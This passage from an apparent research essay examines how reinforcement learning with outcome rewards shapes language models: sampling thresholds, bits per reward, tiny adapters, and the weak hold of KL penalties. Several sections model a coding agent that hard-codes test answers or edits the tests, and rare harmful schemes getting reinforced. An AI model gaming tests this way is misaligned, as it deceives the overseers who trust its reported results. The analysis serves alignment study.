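| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Rotation only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

All three models in the second row could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned from the reward. It had failed all 64 attempts at each of the 150 test problems, but its training logs show that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Those rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to build on, much as easy problems helped Abdulsalam and colleagues' model start learning its compressed procedures. A test on held-out problems can therefore miss a solution that training will find.

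The models in the last row had seen the addition operation only inside combined examples. They still failed almost every time when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in complete solutions. Testing parts in isolation can thus underestimate what a model can do, so a model that fails a test of one part of a harmful strategy may still be able to carry out the whole strategy. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

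Agents that use tools can also start from almost no success. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants while respecting a budget and other constraints. Three Qwen2.5 models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which averaged about nine tool calls each, raised success to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for complete success, and without a KL penalty, then raised it to between 34% and 61%:

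| Model size | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% |

The fine-tuning made the agents capable enough to get the reward, but it also showed them how a stronger model plans, so we can't attribute all of their conduct to the reward.

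### Longer paths through mazes

Mazes give a simple measure of length. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, to write the moves that lead through a pictured maze. The training mazes needed at most five moves. The researchers summarize the result as an increase in the model's reach from two moves to about six:

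| Moves needed | Original, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Original, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the increase depends on the definition of reach. It grew from two moves to five if reach means at least a 1% chance of success in a single attempt, and from four to seven if it means any success in 1,024 attempts. By either definition, the trained model solved mazes only slightly longer than any it had trained on.

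The original model solved no five-move mazes, which is worse than random guessing would be expected to do. A program that knew the path length and picked each of the five moves at random would be right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts it would have a 63% chance of solving a given maze. The original model's worse result suggests that it kept making the same kinds of mistake, and training may have improved results a good deal just by removing them. The trained model's results on six-move mazes are still well above chance, since random moves would succeed only 0.02% of the time.

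The reward also gave partial credit for every correct move before the first mistake. Shen, Zhi and colleagues chose this design because they expected that rewarding only complete success would give the model too little to learn from. Their study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's conduct over more steps, but not that outcome reward alone can do so. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. On extremely hard mathematics problems, outcome rewards produced no progress, while rewards for completing segments of a solution did.

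### When steps depend on one another

The 50-step calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't recover from an error. Both assumptions usually fail.

A model may fail at a chain of steps more often than its accuracy on each step would predict. The model that Motwani and colleagues started from solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. They attribute the difference to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The curriculum seems to have improved mainly these skills. Accuracy on single problems rose only to 86.0%, which by itself would have raised accuracy on two-problem chains to about 38%, but the model reached 58.5%.

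How steps fit together matters, as well as how many there are. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the solutions that models learned in Countdown. Models mastered expressions that split the work evenly between two halves before mastering ones that nest each operation inside the next.

Success at different steps can also be correlated. Suppose the base model works carelessly in 99% of attempts, with 50% reliability at each step, and carefully in the other 1%, with 95% reliability at each step. Its average reliability at the first step is 50.45%, barely different from before. But careful attempts complete the 50-step task 7.7% of the time, so the model completes it about once in 1,300 attempts overall. Training could find these successes directly and make careful work common, which would be reweighting in the ordinary sense. A developer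 therefore can't tell how rare a long behavior is from the average reliability of its steps.

Recovering from failed steps raises the success rate even more. Suppose the model notices each failed step and can try it again, with the same 50% chance each time. With two tries per step, it completes the 50-step task once in about 1.8 million attempts. With four, it completes each step about 94% of the time and the whole task 4.0% of the time, even though its individual choices are no better. Learning to check and retry could therefore provide much of the benefit of improving 50 separate choices.

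This works only if mistakes are visible and reversible, and if the model doesn't repeat them. Persistence can also hurt performance. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at several horizon lengths to operate a computer through its command line. The longest-horizon agent was the most persistent in recovering from errors, which helped on tasks that required recovery. On tasks that a shorter-horizon agent could already do, it often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one such task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, while an agent with half the horizon succeeded in five of eight, and its runs were nearly twice as long as the other agent's.

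### Whether new conduct means a new goal

A model can learn new conduct without acquiring a new goal. In the 50-step example, training could have strengthened 50 separate habits, each triggered by the situation the previous one produced. The model would then complete a task that its base model never completed, without representing the result. Its goal could also come from the prompt rather than from training. Yuan and colleagues' model learned a new way to work out the string it was asked for, but nothing suggests that it had a goal of producing strings when the prompt didn't ask for one.

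Recovery from failed steps is a better reason to expect something goal-like. A model needs some standard of success to check whether a step has worked, and trying another route when a step fails is one mark of a goal-like disposition. Recovery helps on any long task where errors are visible and reversible, so outcome reward on such tasks should favor it over a fixed chain of habits. The standard may still be quite local, such as whether a command ran without an error message. The composition and maze experiments can't settle whether the models learned a goal-like disposition, because none of them blocked a usual step to see whether the model would find another route.

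The sampling threshold also limits which harmful strategies reward can produce. If a 50-step scheme earns nothing until its last step, a model that is unreliable at the individual steps will almost never complete it, so training will rarely have anything to reinforce. A curriculum could teach the model the full scheme if shorter versions also earned reward.

But training on honest work can also remove the obstacle. Once that training has made a model 95% reliable at each step, the model needs only to choose the scheme. If it chose the scheme in 1% of attempts, it would complete it about once in 1,300 attempts, often enough for a large training run to sample and reward it. The competence for long conduct may take many stages of training to build, but a single rare choice that earns more reward than the alternatives may then be enough to turn it toward a different end.

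## How much an outcome reward can teach per attempt

If one rare choice can turn a capable model toward a different end, training may need to teach the model very little to change what it pursues. A small amount of information can select something large that the model already contains. Supporters of the reweighting view argue that outcome rewards must have shallow effects because they can teach so little. Their premise is well supported, but their conclusion is much weaker for this reason.

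### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward answers one such question. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and about 0.08 when p is 1 in 100. A success at those odds would be worth 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, but 99 attempts in 100 end in an expected failure worth about 0.01 bits.

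A model trained to predict text learns from every token. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), training text usually contains about one bit per token that the model could not predict. A worked solution of 10,000 tokens therefore provides about 10,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for an attempt of the same length provides at most one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that the reward provides less than one bit per million generated tokens on the longest tasks. Ord warns that such figures are upper limits on what a model learns.

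Thinking Machines Lab derives the limit for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version,

update = advantage × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the attempt more likely. It depends on the model and the attempt but not on the reward, so the reward affects the update only through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, one update carries at most log₂ B bits of information about the reward, however large the model is.

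This limits only how much information about the reward the update can carry. The update can still change billions of parameters, and it reinforces everything the model wrote in the attempt. An agent that copies a detail from an error message into a successful command may learn that detail, even though the reward did not contain it.

Even added up over a whole training run, outcome rewards carry little information. R1-Zero's training included 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, about as much as 5.3 million tokens of text. Developers pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. Yet this training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 fivefold.

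### How small an adapter can be

If a model learns so little from reward training, a few parameters should be enough to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, these are a single column and a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter adds about three million parameters to the model's eight billion.

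The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, trying many learning rates at each adapter size. Rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full training, within noise. One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the adapter's parameter count. In supervised training, where the model imitates given text, small adapters performed worse than full training once the data exceeded what they could hold.

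Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. They chose a set of random changes to the network in advance and trained only the numbers that control the strength of each one. With 13 numbers (208 bits), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on grade-school word problems. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

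That result may overstate what the model learned. In the setup that Morris and colleagues used for harder problems, the same untrained model scored 88% on the word problems, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from adapting to the prompt or answer format. The average over six benchmarks, most of them harder, is better evidence:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
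| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training only 392 parameters gave the first model 95% of the gain from full training, but gave the second only 70%. On AIME 2024, the second model's score rose from 13.3% to 26.7% with 392 trained parameters and to 40.0% with full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed their style, for example by making their solutions longer.

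Their experiments covered only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found similar compressibility in programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards, then trained a tiny adapter to match the resulting model token by token. These adapters kept 84–97% of the accuracy, though their descriptions were on average 14,796 times shorter.

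These experiments show that a small update can reach a given score, but not that full training changes the model as little or in the same way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

### How many weights change

Full training also seems to leave most of the network's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, including some trained on preferences between answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same (86% for R1-Zero), compared with 6–15% after supervised training.

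The changed weights lay in almost every part of the network. For two models, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but let only those weights change. The resulting models had nearly the same parameters as those from the first run and did at least as well on average.

Rounding is part of the reason so many weights appear unchanged. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight that moves from 1 to 1.002 is still stored as 1. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a test suited to this format and found that 36–92% stayed the same. The two lowest figures came from the long-trained ProRL models. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

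They also found that five training runs that started from the same model, but used different data and methods, changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Rounding alone does not explain this overlap, so the pretrained network seems to influence where the changes go. But training may not need those particular weights. In *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov matched or beat full training by updating a random 1% of parameters.

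R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so changing even 14% of them means changing about 94 billion. This count is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior changed.

### What the reward leaves in memory

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured stored information more directly. They trained the same adapter on a small Qwen model to do three-digit addition, using either supervised training or GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how much better each model predicted the answers to its 2,000 training problems than to new ones. To correct for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the same measure for models trained on other sums. By this measure, supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its training problems and GRPO about 57.

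In another test, the training data contained secret codes that the model could not work out from the prompt. The model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes under supervised training and none under GRPO. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the 1,536 answers sampled per code during GRPO were correct. No correct eight-digit code was ever sampled.

GRPO could still memorize sums because the model often produced the right answer, and each reward then reinforced the whole answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model does not produce, but that GRPO can still store answers the model produces often. Their measure excludes any learning that helps equally on new problems, so the 57 bits do not estimate how much skill or motivation GRPO added.

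### Why a few bits can be enough

Beren Millidge had been puzzled by the success of reward training and offers an explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay Millidge labels speculative. Millidge suggests that a reward provides far fewer bits than text prediction, but all of them are about success, while most of the bits in text prediction concern details that hardly affect whether a task succeeds, such as which of two synonyms comes next.

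This fits the earlier grammar and string-function experiments, where GRPO outperformed rejection fine-tuning even though rejection fine-tuning learns from every token of a successful attempt. Morris and colleagues' comparison of 91% with 83% also supports this, but less clearly, because their supervised models imitated solutions that the models had not written.

Still, training can identify useful steps only over many attempts, and Millidge assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. If a test suite accepts hard-coded answers, the same few bits of reward teach hard-coding just as precisely.

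On Millidge's account, reward training works when the desired behavior is only a few bits away from what the model already does. It could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", which is further text prediction on material that resembles the target tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to work.

But a few bits can change a model's behavior a lot. Millidge notes that a small change in a large model's parameters can greatly change its policy. In the earlier 50-step example, the log-probability of that one sequence rose by 46 bits, yet a single change that made the model work more carefully at every step could produce the whole increase.

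### Selecting a goal with ten bits

Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a pretrained model already represents 1,000 objectives, such as passing the tests, pleasing the user or finishing quickly. Selecting one takes about 10 bits, and selecting one of a million takes about 20. Building an objective the model does not already represent could take far more bits.

A message this short can redirect a great deal of behavior, as prompts do. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a ten-token instruction contains at most 172 bits, fewer than Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers hold. Yet it can set the goal for a run of millions of tokens, because the model can already interpret the words and act on them. A small change to the weights could have a similar effect if it altered which objective the model pursues when the prompt doesn't specify one. No one has yet shown this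 for a long-horizon goal.

The rewards also have to favor the objective. Suppose attempts that follow it pass 60% of the time, while other attempts pass 50%. Each pass-or-fail result would then provide about 0.029 bits of evidence for telling the two rates apart, so collecting ten bits would take roughly 340 attempts. If the rates were 51% and 50%, it would take about 35,000. Real training uses its data less efficiently, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts far exceed both numbers. If the rates were equal, no amount of data would help, and the motive the model learned would depend on the prior over motives.

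A narrow reward can shift behavior well beyond its own task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. After training, it also behaved more selfishly when dividing money in another game and gave more self-centered answers on a questionnaire. Training seems to have strengthened a general tendency toward selfishness, though none of these tests shows a model pursuing selfish ends over a long task.

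### A representation that reward training recruits

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) examines what reward changes inside a model. The researchers trained language models to walk through mazes made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, where one emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. For each of these two emoji, they averaged the model's internal activity on moves toward it and subtracted the average for other moves. This gave a reward direction and a punishment direction in the model's activity, which were nearly opposite.

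They then added these directions to the model's activity during tasks unrelated to mazes, a technique called steering. The punishment direction made the model describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and backtrack excessively. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping the emoji gave similar results, so the effects did not come from the symbols.

The directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze, including one that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues infer that pretraining had already produced a "functional welfare" axis, a representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, and that the maze rewards became attached to it. David Africa's independent replication, *functional-wellbeing*, measured how closely the two directions opposed each other on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means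 unrelated. The values were −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, and +0.09 for a Llama model that failed to master the maze.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a related representation in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current strategy is likely to succeed. Steering the model toward high expected success suppressed self-correction. A model with such a representation already has part of what it needs to notice failure and try another route, so training would not have to build that part from one-bit rewards.

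But a representation of how well things are going could serve many different goals, so finding one does not show which goal the model has, or whether it has a lasting goal at all. Han and colleagues did not rigorously test whether trained models would seek the rewarded emoji outside the maze. The effects also largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so they are not specific to reward.

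The maze is also a poor stand-in for a long task with one final score, because the model gets feedback throughout. Africa describes the original reward as +20 for the good emoji, −10 for the bad one and −0.1 for every ordinary step. The study did not measure how many bits it took to recruit the axis. It also does not claim that the models experience anything.

### What a bit count can say about depth

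Tan and colleagues' secret codes show that an outcome reward can't supply arbitrary details that the model almost never produces. So if a trained model has a detailed and unusual goal, most of that detail probably came from pretraining, other training data or what the model read while working. This is the strongest conclusion from counting bits, and to this extent the information argument supports the reweighting view.

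A short update also can't store a long list of memorized responses. Zhu, Alur and Kang use this to limit how far a model's accuracy can fall on new problems from the same source as the training problems. For their set of 456,285 mathematics problems, their formula implies that if an update fits in 6,000 bits, accuracy on new problems will, with 95% confidence, be no more than about eight percentage points below training accuracy. Such an update is far too small to hold a separate rule for each problem, so it must rely on something more general, though this could be as modest as writing longer solutions. The guarantee doesn't apply to problems from a different source.

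The number of bits a model learns from reward doesn't show whether it has learned a modest rule or a goal. Ten bits might select an answer format or an objective that guides the model through a million tokens of work. The bit count doesn't show whether the model will find another way when blocked or override conflicting instructions.

We also can't infer much about an objective's robustness from the number of bits needed to select it. If ten bits are enough to select one objective, ten more from later training could in principle select a different one, but only if the later tasks reward the two objectives differently.

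## How firmly training holds a model to its pretrained behavior

If a few bits of reward are enough to redirect a model, then what keeps it close to its pretrained behavior matters. The constraint usually cited is the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) describes this penalty as an anchor and argues that it suppresses alternative ways of reasoning. How firmly it holds the model depends on its weight, and many developers have dropped the penalty.

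### The exact trade-off

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model writes a whole attempt y, π(y) the probability under the trained policy, and r(y) the attempt's reward. Training tries to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the attempts that the trained policy writes. To find the best policy, define a new distribution

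π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*.

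With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by exp(1/β), leaves failures alone and then rescales. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β):

| β | Factor on the odds | A success rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes | Starting rate that becomes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% | 1 in 22,000 |
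| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.9999% | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | effectively 100% | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |

The change is abrupt because the penalty for moving to a rare behavior grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Making a one-in-10,000 success certain requires a divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2. The penalty is then 9.2β, which is less than the reward of 1 whenever β is below about 0.11.

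The formula also preserves the reference model's ratios among successful attempts, so the penalty restrains a bad strategy more when a good one also earns the reward. Suppose a coding agent hard-codes test answers once in 10,000 attempts, and β is 0.1. On a task that it can solve honestly half the time, the optimal policy hard-codes about once in 5,000 attempts, because the probability of honest solutions grows by the same factor. On a task that it can't solve honestly, hard-coding is the only way to pass, and the optimal policy does it in 69% of attempts.

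All this describes the optimum, which a real run may never reach, since it has to sample a success before it can reinforce one.

### What a published coefficient means

Published coefficients such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04 or R1-Zero's 0.001 can't be looked up directly in the table, because the β in the formula weighs the reward for a whole attempt against its total divergence, while real recipes average over tokens. If a recipe gives an attempt its full reward but penalizes only the average divergence per token, the effective β for a 10,000-token attempt is 10,000 times smaller than the published coefficient. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes GRPO with the reward term and the penalty inside the same average, so the length largely cancels.

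GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. When one attempt in eight succeeds, this triples the reward's contribution to the update, which has the same relative effect as cutting β to a third. When all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty affects the update.

No one can compute the divergence over all possible texts, so recipes estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimators, which developers can either subtract from the reward or add to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. Adding that log-ratio to the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so even β = 1 only adds noise and doesn't systematically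 pull the policy toward the reference model. This noise destabilized several of the paper's runs.

Training with GRPO's usual KL penalty is stable, but the penalty in effect acts on forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL in the formula. Reverse KL averages over what the trained model writes, while forward KL averages over what the reference model would write at that token. A training recipe can therefore list a KL penalty that doesn't hold the model to the reference model in the way the formula describes.

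### Penalty, update limit and sampling

Two other features of training also keep a policy close to something, and writers easily confuse them with the penalty.

One constraint is clipping, which limits each update. After the model generates a batch of attempts, training stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it exceeds a set multiple of its value when the batch was generated. Lu and colleagues set this multiple at 1.28. The limit applies afresh to each batch, starting from the updated model, so it slows change but doesn't cap the total. At 1.28 times per batch, a token's probability could rise from one in 10,000 to one half in 35 batches.

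Sampling also keeps a model close to its pretrained behavior, because each update can reinforce only what the current policy already does. This is true even without a penalty for diverging from the base model, but the current policy moves away from the base model as training proceeds.

Some penalties use a reference policy that changes during training. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents for extremely long tasks, penalizes divergence from the policy of the previous training iteration. Such a penalty slows change much as clipping does, without tying the agent to its pretrained behavior. Replacing the reference model from time to time, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, has a similar effect. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, every stage multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Ten stages at β = 1 would raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to 69%, the same as one stage at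 β = 0.1.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

Lu and colleagues say it is common to drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they name three well-known GRPO variants that do so: DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. The variants' developers argued that staying close to the reference model could limit reasoning performance.

Some evidence suggests that weakening or removing the KL penalty, whose weight is β, improves scores. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Lower values gave higher scores in both stable training setups. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, DAPO without a penalty averaged 53.9% on mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B, against 48.7% for GRPO with β = 0.001. But their DAPO runs also used looser clipping, so the gain may not come from removing the penalty.

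Lee and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO while training adapters on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training reward rose, but average pass@1 on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 26.6% to 25.8%, and pass@256 fell from 71.4% to 70.1%. These drops are small compared with the variation between random seeds, which was about two to three points for pass@1 on the AIME problems alone. Still, the rise in training reward brought no gain on the benchmarks, which suggests that the unpenalized model was overfitting its training problems.

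In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty could prevent such overfitting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference model. Without a penalty, the score soon fell even though training reward kept rising. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped further progress. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance quickly got worse.

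They attribute the failure to reverse KL. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly. A model can abandon some of its old behavior while reverse KL stays low. For example, if the reference model uses a method in 10% of attempts and the trained model stops using it but keeps everything else in proportion, reverse KL is only about 0.11. Forward KL grows without limit as the method disappears.

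In Huang and colleagues' runs, changing the training samples kept the model near its starting behavior more effectively than penalizing it for moving away. They added one correct attempt written by the reference model to each group, which stabilized training where the penalty had failed. Combined with a change to the objective, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 37.1% to 43.0%.

A small penalty can still help keep training stable. Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning the copy of the model that generates attempts lags behind the copy being updated. In two of their four combinations, Shah and colleagues found that training at lags of 5 to 20 updates was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005. A developer might therefore keep a small penalty to prevent a crash, even though it does little to preserve pretrained behavior.

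The penalty also explains less of the narrowing in trained models than its critics suggest. Deng and colleagues point out that reverse KL can never give probability to an attempt that the reference model assigns exactly zero, but language models normally assign every text some probability. The table shows how much more likely a rare success can become under a weak penalty. Yue and colleagues also observed narrowing without any penalty. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, a 7B model trained with the reverse KL penalty scored 25% on a set of hard AIME 2024 problems where its base model scored zero.

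### Staying close without a penalty

Training a model on its own samples also helps preserve its existing behavior. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised training or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models' scores fell much more.

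The best predictor of this forgetting was the forward KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task. A simple curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the change in internal activity predicted forgetting as well.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. Two trained on the model's own attempts and two on fixed examples from elsewhere, and one method of each type also penalized wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts stayed closer to the base model, whether or not they penalized wrong answers. In the image experiment, supervised training could do even better than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing behavior.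 The advantage therefore comes from training on examples close to what the model already does, rather than from reward itself.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, a policy trained with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the base model with its failures removed, which is also what the earlier formula gives as β approaches zero. On a hard task, this policy can still be far from the base model. When the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even the nearest policy that always succeeds is at a divergence of 9.2.

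Later results show that training doesn't always preserve old behavior. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B lost a good deal of its mathematical ability when its penalty lacked the term that protects existing correct answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can preserve old behavior in a simplified model, but the objective there has a target that already includes that behavior, which a bare outcome reward lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their finding holds at the scale of the largest models.

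### Collapse onto the likeliest strategy

Removing the penalty may also change which successful strategies a model keeps. According to Cheng and colleagues, a model trained without any penalty ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. With an extremely weak penalty, the strategies it keeps stay in the same proportions as in the base model.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 30% of attempts and strategy B in 10%, both always succeed, and everything else fails. Removing the failures exactly would leave A at 75% and B at 25%, the same ratio of three to one. But gradient training adjusts a score for each strategy, and in the simplest policy the score of a strategy that always succeeds rises at the rate

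probability of the strategy × (1 − overall success rate)

A's score rises three times as fast as B's because the model samples A three times as often. As A's lead grows, its score rises even faster. The process slows as success approaches 100% but never stops, so given unlimited training, the model eventually samples only A. Even a tiny penalty eventually restores the three-to-one ratio, because once nearly all attempts succeed, only the penalty still distinguishes A from B.

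This appears to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, in which the ratio stays the same even without a penalty, but the two results assume different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as a series of exact reweightings that multiply the probability of every success by the same factor, while Cheng and colleagues follow the gradient on the scores. Real networks share parameters between strategies, and their training stops long before any limit, so neither result predicts their exact proportions.

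Cheng and colleagues report a similar concentration in practice. On one programming problem, 16 answers from the base model used three approaches, and all 16 from the trained model used the same one. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a format that was initially in the minority became dominant when it was more accurate. The prediction that the likeliest strategy will dominate therefore applies most directly to strategies that succeed equally well.

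The same reasoning could apply to motives that earn equal reward. The earlier calculation, in which the relative shares of such motives never change, assumes exact reweighting. Under gradient training without a penalty, the more common motive could displace the other even though both earn the same reward. No one has tested this for motives. If it happens, the trained model would behave more uniformly than its base model, and pretraining would still determine which motive dominates.

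### Small averages and rare situations

Even a penalty that keeps the average divergence low can allow a complete reversal in a rare situation. Suppose that in one task out of 10,000 a coding agent finds that it can edit the tests. Before training it does so 0.1% of the time, and afterward 99% of the time. The divergence in that situation is

0.99 × log(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.999) ≈ 6.8

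Averaged over all tasks, the divergence from test editing is only about 0.0007. If the agent instead learned a slight preference between two equally common ways of opening its answer, choosing one of them 52% of the time in every task, the average divergence would be 0.0008. A developer who watched only the average would see less change from the test editing than from the preference for one opening.

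The penalty would not prevent the reversal either. At β = 0.1, it is 0.68 in that situation, less than the reward of 1 the agent gains by editing the tests when that is the only way to pass. An agent given a million tasks a day would go from editing tests about once every ten days to editing them 99 times a day.

The length of a run dilutes the average divergence per token in the same way. A single decision may determine the outcome of a 100,000-token run and add almost nothing to that average. Situations that never arise in training add nothing at all, so the penalty does not directly limit how behavior changes in those situations.

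### How far "KL-anchored" describes long-horizon agents

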